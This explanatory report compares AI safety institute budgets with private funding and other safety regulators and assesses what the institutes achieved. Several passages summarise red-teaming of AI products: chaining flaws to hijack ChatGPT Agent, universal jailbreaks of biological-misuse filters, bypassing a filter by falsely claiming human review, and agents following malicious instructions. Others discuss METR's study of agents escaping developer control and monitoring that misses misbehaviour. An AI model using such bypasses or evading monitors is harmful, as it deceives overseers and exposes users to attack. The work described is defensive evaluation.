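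## How do institute budgets compare with private funding for AI safety?

Private funders gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025, about seven times the UK institute's budget of $80 million a year. They expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, or 23 times that budget, although by the start of November named grants accounted for only about a third of the money. Private money can pay for much of an institute's research and testing, but it doesn't bring access to state secrets, and a few donors decide where most of it goes.

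### Who gives the money

Both totals are sums of the figures for the 13 funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a funding platform that also makes grants. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses. Money can be counted twice when one funder on the list gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Plan for all catastrophic risks |
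| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target from a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly recommended grants |
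| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private information given to Manifund |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mixed |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The $409 million combines $324 million from its fund for advanced AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself counts $351 million for 2025, covering technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field. The $1 billion for 2026 includes work on other catastrophes, so part of the apparent increase comes from counting more kinds of work.

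Much less of the 2026 money is visible as grants. By the autumn, Coefficient's public database listed $287 million for the year. It left out at least three large awards: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These bring Coefficient's total to about $527 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended another $63 million, and Manifund and the training organisation BlueDot Impact had given $16 million between them, for a combined total of about $606 million.

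Even this total includes promises as well as payments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, withdrew one published recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The gap between promises and payments is wider at the OpenAI Foundation, which had announced $815 million of commitments across all its causes by late September but had paid out less than $200 million. On the other hand, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis publish few of their grants, so the true total for 2026 is probably well above $606 million.

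### Private totals beside public budgets

The UK institute's $88 million for 2025/26 would have placed it second among these funders in 2025, but it would rank sixth on expected spending for 2026. The US center's $10 million is about what the GTR AI Safety Fund, a new German programme with four staff, expects to give in a year. Coefficient's grant to Resolution would fund the UK institute for two years or the US center for 16.

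These ratios are a poor guide to how spending on testing compares, because private funders pay for many other things, including university research, policy work, courses and career changes. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200 each. Grants like these may help people become testers by 2028, but they don't fund the testing of models in 2026. The fairest figure to compare with an institute's budget would be a total for evaluations alone, which Manifund doesn't give.

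Private funders act faster than governments. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in about five days, while the UK institute's official budget stayed flat for four years until the Chancellor added to it. But private funders can also stop giving quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money apparently never arrived.

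The field also depends on very few donors. Moskovitz gave $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026, and is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. Growing public interest in AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

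New donors may come from the AI companies. TNW, a technology news site, reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. TNW objects that the amount of independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized. Some funders try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grants support.

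### METR's work at Anthropic

The best empirical evidence on whether a privately funded body can do an institute's job comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk of AI agents used inside companies escaping their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October and November it published three reviews of Anthropic, the first based on a single company report and the other two on much wider access.

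*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate as low the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend). But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

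They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. A review of a company's report can only cover what the company noticed. If monitoring misses a model's bad behaviour, the report will omit it, and a report on a dangerous model can look much like a report on a safe one. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also stops holding as models improve.

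For the more in-depth November work, METR staff equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says Anthropic offered them metrics on its model training and the computing it uses, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

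METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised METR. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but not what they contained.

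A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

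METR, a private evaluator, found that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. Governments set up institutes to make this kind of discovery. The work took about half a person-year of staff time. If a year of an evaluator's time costs $400,000, that is about $210,000, or 0.3% of the UK institute's budget. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

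The low price depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team would get access like that of employees. The new terms give Anthropic no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

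Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The November reviews, published after this criticism, count against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it, but they don't answer Gyges's point about authority. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence, using a power that METR has no way to acquire.

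### Evaluators, auditors and institutes compared

| | METR | Auditor hired by the company | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About half a staff-year for the November work | A fee, paid by the company | $80 million a year | Up to $10 million a year |
| Unreleased models | Internal data and scores in November, but no use of the models | Whatever the contract allows | Tests some before release, by agreement | Tests some before release, by agreement |
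| Classified information | No general access | Only with clearance and government consent | Through government partners | Through other agencies |
| Independence from the company | No fee from Anthropic, but social ties | The company chooses and pays | Public budget, plus company money for some grants | Public budget |
| Power to compel | None | None beyond the contract | None | None |

The institutes' clearest advantage is access to classified information. Testing whether a model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons requires knowing which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. In 2025 Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads, a role that a charity with ten times METR's money could not have filled.

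But a government body is also exposed to politics. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from the UK institute, while METR's staff worked at Anthropic throughout the month. METR has also been able to publish its conclusions about Anthropic, while the US center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform.

### Auditors that the companies hire

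Six AI companies agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other companies have signed. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so a nonprofit such as METR might qualify, not only a commercial firm.

Besides METR, Anthropic is already working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Financial independence is hard for a commercial auditor, because it relies on fees from its clients and so has a reason to keep them happy.

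Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The risks of an AI model are much harder to measure than smoke, so an AI auditor's errors would be harder to catch. The same remedies could still work if someone other than the companies assigned the auditors and repeated some of their tests. An institute could do both for much less than it would cost to examine every model itself.

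### Liability, and who pays for the largest losses

The threat of being sued is another substitute for an institute. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to find dangers before they hurt anyone, and its insurer has a reason to check. This works well for losses the company can afford.

Suppose a company could pay out at most $100 billion, and each year it has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. Such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, would therefore refuse to spend $200 million a year to remove the risk, even though that would save society five times as much.

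Compulsory insurance wouldn't close the gap, because insurers can't cover the full trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held a little over $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon, and that has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes too. AI losses are also hard to spread. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so premiums from the houses that don't burn pay for the ones that do. But if ten thousand hospitals use the same model, one flaw could produce ten thousand claims in a week.

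The government often bears losses above the insurers' limit. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident cost far more than the plant's owner could pay, and the Japanese state took control of the company. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress agreed the next year to share the largest losses. Because governments rarely refuse to help after a catastrophe, they are already insuring AI companies against the worst cases without collecting a premium. In the example, up to $900 million a year of expected loss falls on the state or on uncompensated victims.

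An ordinary insurer in that position would inspect the property. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI, proposing that governments formally cover developers' largest losses and charge each developer according to its risk. Even without such a scheme, the state has a financial reason to know how likely a disaster is, and an institute is one way to find out. The argument doesn't determine how large the institute's budget should be, and it is weakest for the most extreme disasters, because there might be no functioning state left to pay anyone.

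### The case for leaving it to the market

Private insurers have improved safety before without state action. Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, founded a mutual fire insurer in 1835 after his insurer refused to charge him less for a safer mill. Such mutuals inspected their members' factories and later pressed members to install sprinklers. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout expects that if the law makes AI developers buy insurance, insurers will do similar work by modelling how accidents could happen and monitoring developers. Insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them a financial incentive to be accurate that institutes may lack.

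Courts could also make companies pay for some of the risks that insurers can't cover. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes extra damages in smaller cases where the company had risked a much larger disaster. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. But a model might cause too little harm before a disaster for anyone to sue, and judges would need a credible estimate of the disaster that didn't happen.

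Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the required safety results and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of them. These regulators could pay market salaries and compete to find better tests, both of which are difficult for a public body with a fixed budget. They might also compete to be lenient, since the companies choose among them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing licences from regulators that fail. Officials would have to test some models themselves to judge independently which regulators are too lax.

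## How do institute budgets compare with those of other safety regulators?

American regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines each spend roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year on safety. That is 12 to 31 times the UK institute's budget and about 100 to 250 times the US center's. Most of the money pays for licensing and inspection, which the institutes don't do. Compared with the budgets of regulators' research arms alone, the UK institute's budget is typical, but the US center's is still small.

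### What other regulators spend

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects America's civilian reactors, has $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than twice as much for human medicines alone, according to its *Food and Drug Administration Operating Plan for FY 2026*.

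The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spends most of its money on running air traffic control, so the part comparable to an AI safety institute is its safety oversight office. The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists the office's budget, and its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* gives the office's staff count for January 2026.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and orders recalls. The table counts only its vehicle safety programme. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* also lists $209.6 million for work on how people drive and about $1 billion mainly for grants to the states.

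Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a budget of £110.8 million for 2026/27, almost exactly the same as the year before, according to its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026).

| Regulator | Annual budget | Staff | Share from industry fees | Share of industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | $971.5 million | 2,802 | 84% | 2.7% |
| FAA safety oversight | $1,800 million | 7,477 | Under 1% | 0.7% |
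| FDA human drugs | $2,498 million | 6,929 | 73% | 0.5% |
| NHTSA vehicle safety | $200 million | 390 | None | 0.03% |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235 million | – | None | – |
| ONR (UK) | $148 million | – | Charges the sites it regulates | – |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes yearly revenue of $36 billion from nuclear electricity (800 billion kilowatt-hours at 4.5 cents), $250 billion for American airlines, $500 billion for prescription drugs after discounts, and $770 billion for new cars and light trucks. ONR has no figure because much of its work is at waste and defence sites, which have little or no sales revenue. The budgets of the UK institute and the US center equal 0.08% and 0.01% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the share for car safety is between the two.

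Britain's other safety regulators also rely heavily on charges. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency gets most of its income from drug companies' fees, and the Civil Aviation Authority recovers nearly all its costs from airlines, airports and others it regulates. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that Ofcom, the communications regulator, expected to spend £169 million by March 2025 on setting up its new online safety work, including £56 million already spent. The remaining £113 million comes to about £57 million a year over two years, close to the UK institute's £60 million a year.

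The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips, and belongs to the same department as the US center. It received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Senate's bill for the following year would raise that to $414.2 million, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The increase is about 18 times the center's budget. The same bill would cut the budget of NIST, the agency that tests AI models, from $1.85 billion to $1.1 billion.

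### Why the totals mislead

A regulator's costs grow with the number of people and products it licenses. At the end of 2025 the FAA's safety office oversaw about 7,000 air operators, 1,300 approved manufacturers and 1.4 million pilots, a third of whom fly drones. It also investigates accidents and enforces drug and alcohol testing. An AI safety institute examines at most a few dozen models a year and issues no licences.

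Nuclear reactors are closer in number to frontier models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has requested $373.5 million for fiscal 2027 to oversee 95 power reactors and 29 smaller facilities. Excluding head-office costs, that is at most about $3.9 million per power reactor, compared with about $2.7 million per model if the UK institute had 30 models to test. The two budgets are much closer per item than in total. But NRC inspectors return to the same reactors every year, while AI testers must learn how each new model behaves.

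Regulators also leave a lot of testing to companies. A drug company pays for its own clinical trials and the FDA's reviewers check the results, so the FDA's $2.5 billion is only a small part of the cost of finding out whether medicines are safe. An AI institute runs many of its own tests, which makes each product more expensive to examine. If the law required AI companies to submit evidence of safety, as drug companies must, an institute could spend more of its money on checking that evidence.

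It is fairer to compare an institute with the part of a regulator that does research and testing than with the whole regulator. The NRC's research programme on operating reactors has 99 staff and a budget of $42.6 million in fiscal 2026, about a tenth of what the agency spends directly on those reactors. The NRC's total budget is 97 times the US center's, but the research programme's is only about four times the center's. The UK institute's budget is nearly twice the programme's.

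Other research arms give a similar picture:

- The FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research, which studies how substances harm the body, has $71.8 million and 199 staff. It receives no industry fees.
- NHTSA's vehicle safety research has $36.6 million, plus $70 million in supplemental funding.
- The FAA's research account has $290 million, but only about 15% of that pays its own 174 staff. Most of the rest goes to contracts and grants, and its subjects include unleaded fuel as well as crashes and fires.

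The UK institute's $80 million is within this range, while the US center's $10 million is about a quarter of the smallest figure. None of these research arms matches an institute exactly. The NRC's programme, for instance, supports inspectors who can act on its findings, while an institute has to persuade someone else to act.

### How industry fees work

By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover as much of its budget through fees as practicable, apart from some excluded activities. Companies pay for their own licence applications and inspections, and an annual charge on licence holders covers most other costs, such as research and writing rules. For fiscal 2026, fees cover $818.9 million of the budget and taxpayers cover the other $152.6 million.

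The excluded activities include university research and the development of rules for advanced reactors. If developing those rules were not excluded, the owners of today's reactors would have to pay for rules that mainly help their future competitors.

Congress sets the NRC's total budget, and the fees reduce what the Treasury has to contribute, so the NRC can't enlarge its budget by charging more. The FDA's fees also need Congress's approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts them as one of the FDA's two kinds of appropriation, alongside money from the Treasury's general fund.

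The share that companies pay varies widely even within the FDA. Fees cover 1% of its food programme, 73% of its drug programme and all of the $688 million for its tobacco center. Tobacco companies pay according to their market share, whether or not they have asked the FDA for anything, so their fees work like a levy. Congress has tried to stop fees from replacing taxes. For some programmes, the FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps its contribution above a set level. In 2026 the medical devices programme received an extra $8.2 million of public money to meet this condition.

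An AI institute couldn't copy the NRC's charge for services without a change in the law. A reactor owner pays because it can't operate without a licence, but an AI company billed for voluntary testing can stop submitting its models. A levy avoids this problem because the company owes the same amount however many of its models the institute tests. In Britain, for example, Ofcom already charges large online platforms fees linked to their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act.

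### Do fees make a regulator lenient?

A regulator that relies on companies' money may become reluctant to upset them. The FDA increasingly relies on company fees, which cover nearly 51% of its total budget in 2026. That is a historic high, according to *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The 2027 request would raise the share to about 54%, based on figures in Eglovitch's *FDA budget proposal* (2026).

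Drug companies have less power over the FDA than the factories in Gujarat had over their pollution auditors. A drug company can't hire a different regulator, and the FDA can keep the fee even if it rejects the drug. The industry's influence is more indirect. It negotiates the terms of the drug fee law with the FDA before Congress renews the law every five years, and the FDA promises to complete most reviews by set deadlines.

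*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the funding, and a levy without such conditions might not cause it.

A regulator funded by taxes can still be lax. The FAA collects only about $12 million a year in certification fees, and most of its money comes from a trust fund that receives taxes on tickets and fuel. Yet before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane.

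The FAA still depends on outsiders to carry out checks on its behalf. At the end of 2025 it had 8,452 of these "designees", compared with 7,477 staff in its safety office. Some are doctors who examine pilots, and others work for the manufacturers whose planes they check. Since the crashes, Congress has required closer FAA oversight of designees inside companies, and the FAA has clarified its procedures for dealing with anyone who interferes with the designees' work.

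AI institutes depend on companies for access to models, so a company can punish an institute for an unwelcome finding by withholding access, even if it has never funded the institute. The UK institute currently has public funding and voluntary access. A compulsory levy combined with a legal right to test models could make it more independent.

### Does parity justify a larger budget?

Whether the table supports larger budgets for AI institutes depends heavily on which regulator is the model. At the NRC's rate of 2.7% of industry revenue, an AI industry with revenue of $100 billion would support a budget of $2.7 billion a year. At the car safety rate, it would support about $30 million, a third of the two institutes' combined budget. Comparing budgets alone doesn't show which rate is right for AI institutes.

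The budgets also don't closely follow the number of deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, yet the NRC has nearly five times the budget of NHTSA's vehicle safety programme. No accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation. The NRC may be doing its job well, or it may be spending more than the danger warrants, and its budget alone isn't enough to tell which.

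There is better evidence that governments pay inconsistent prices for safety. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for more than 500 American measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The study is old, and these are mostly the costs of the measures themselves, not of running the agencies. But if one area of safety policy can pay more than 50 times as much as another for the same benefit, an institute that matches another regulator's budget could be copying that regulator's mistakes.

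Past disasters explain some of the differences. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. More recently, the FAA has asked for $7.4 million and 63 more posts in 2027 to strengthen its oversight of air traffic control, partly in response to the investigation of the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people. It also cites two safety reviews and an international audit.

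AI has had no comparable disaster, so if an AI safety institute's budget also grew only in response to disasters, it would stay small however large the risk was. This is a reason to distrust the present budget, but it doesn't show what the right one would be. After a disaster, a government might also spend too much on preventing a repeat and too little on preventing other kinds of accidents.

Some existing budgets may be too high. In 2025, a British government taskforce called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation, and the government accepted all 47 of its recommendations. The NRC has requested 8% less money for 2027, partly because it expects licensing and inspection to become more efficient. NHTSA's staff fell from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, and the FAA's research account would drop from $290 million to $165 million under the 2027 request. If matching other regulators' budgets were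 a sound rule for AI institutes, these cuts would be a reason to cut the institutes' budgets too, even though the risks of AI have not changed.

A more useful comparison is with the NRC's research on operating reactors alone. The US center's $10 million is about a quarter of what the NRC spends on that research, though AI changes far faster than reactor technology. The center's budget needs a justification, and one might be that the UK institute, METR and the companies already do much of the work and the center can use their results. That would be reasonable if they shared their findings fully and looked for the same dangers, but the US government has information about weapons that most of them can't see.

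Money should move to AI testing only if the next million dollars spent there would prevent more harm than the last million spent on inspecting reactors or crash-testing cars. An agency's total budget doesn't show how much harm its last or next million dollars would prevent.

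## What have the institutes delivered for the money?

The institutes' best-documented achievement is finding security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, which the companies then fixed. Nobody has shown how much harm those fixes prevented. Most of the institutes' other work has produced useful findings, but there is little public evidence that anyone acted differently because of them.

The institutes spend their money on outputs such as tests and research papers. These outputs matter if they change decisions, for example when a developer repairs a safeguard, and if those decisions prevent harm. There is less evidence at each step, because budgets and papers are mostly public, while companies and ministers make many of their decisions in private and an attack that never happens leaves no record.

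| Output | Did it change a decision? | Did it prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | Yes, according to both companies | Probably some, but nobody has measured it |
| Comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | Not shown | Not shown |
| Experiments on political persuasion | Not shown | Not shown |
| Research grants | They let researchers start projects | Too early to tell |

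### Flaws that companies fixed

In July 2025 the US center worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Its testers found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day.

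From May 2025 the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. By the time GPT-5 came out in August, they had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain the filters that detect dangerous requests.

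Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's filters. Testers found they could bypass an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that flaw, but another attack exposed such a basic weakness that the company restructured its safeguards.

These are the companies' own accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to them for the details, and NIST does the same for the US center. The companies had a reason to write favorably, because a good report on voluntary testing weakens the case for compulsory testing. But they also admitted specific weaknesses in their own products, which makes the accounts more credible than general praise would be.

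How much danger the fixes removed is harder to estimate. The UK testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and did not risk being banned. OpenAI notes that malicious users without this access would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Fixing the last few flaws may therefore have removed less danger than fixing the first ones.

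Safeguards improved between model generations. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from late 2025, said that the AI Security Institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute can claim some of the credit for the improvement, but the companies were also working on their safeguards without it. The improvement may not last, because in February 2026 the institute published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

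### Measuring how far behind open models are

The UK institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in cyber security, and each model had five attempts at each task. The four-month figure comes from this test, in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

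The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. The institute gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind, and because a model that stalls partway may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

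The headline range oversimplifies the results a little. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. Better closed models already existed at that time, so DeepSeek's gap on long attacks was more than seven months. The institute also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

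A hospital's security manager could use the finding to decide how soon to replace old software. But the National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to strengthen their defences, and the institute presented its results as support for that advice. The finding may have persuaded some people who had ignored the advice, though there is no public evidence that it did.

The institutes can also test an open-weight model before anyone can download it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI (2026) published a joint British and American assessment. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting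 attacks. Neither government could prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights, so the assessment's value depended on what defenders did with a few days' notice.

### Research and grants

The UK institute also does research that companies have less reason to pay for. In December 2025 *Science* published its study *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

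The result is useful to a government deciding what to monitor. If special training matters more than model size, a political campaign could build a persuasive model without the resources of a frontier company, and a rule covering only the largest models would not apply to it. No government appears to have changed a rule because of the study, though it came out only a year ago.

Grants are at an earlier stage, and many of the funded projects have had less than a year to produce findings. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives a limit of £200,000 per project for the £5 million Challenge Fund, so the fund can support at least 25 projects. The whole fund equals one month of the institute's budget. An earlier programme made 20 awards in April 2025, and the much larger Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026. The average grant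 pays only to start a piece of research.

Some of the institute's advice clearly reaches the people in charge. Its November 2026 letter may have contributed to the Prime Minister's call for an international agreement, but he might have made that call anyway. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. This work could plausibly change decisions, though much of it will probably stay secret.

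### The US center's troubles

For its size, the US center did well at first. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that the two companies signed the center's first testing agreements with companies in August 2024. By the end of that year, the center and the UK institute had jointly tested new models from both companies before release. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the center reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With up to $10 million a year, the center could not have matched the UK institute's range of research, but it found at least one serious flaw in a widely used product.

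The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, and other staff have left. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November the center's officials had instructions to report informally to a White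 House office.

The center may still influence decisions, since it has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and a private warning to the White House could have more effect than a public report. But a hospital or a foreign government can't act on a report it never sees, and outsiders can't check whether the center's tests are any good. Congress is considering a larger budget for the center while the public has much less evidence of what the current one buys.

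### What each output costs

Few of these outputs have a meaningful price. The UK institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If it had spent its 2025/26 allocation of £66 million in each of those years, the average would be at most £4.4 million per system. The money also paid for grants and research unrelated to any one system, so testing each system cost less than that.

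The computing for a single test costs little. One run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Most of the expense is hiring people who can build a realistic test and interpret the results. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, so its £60 million budget comes to less than £600,000 for each of them, including computing, grants, buildings and support staff.

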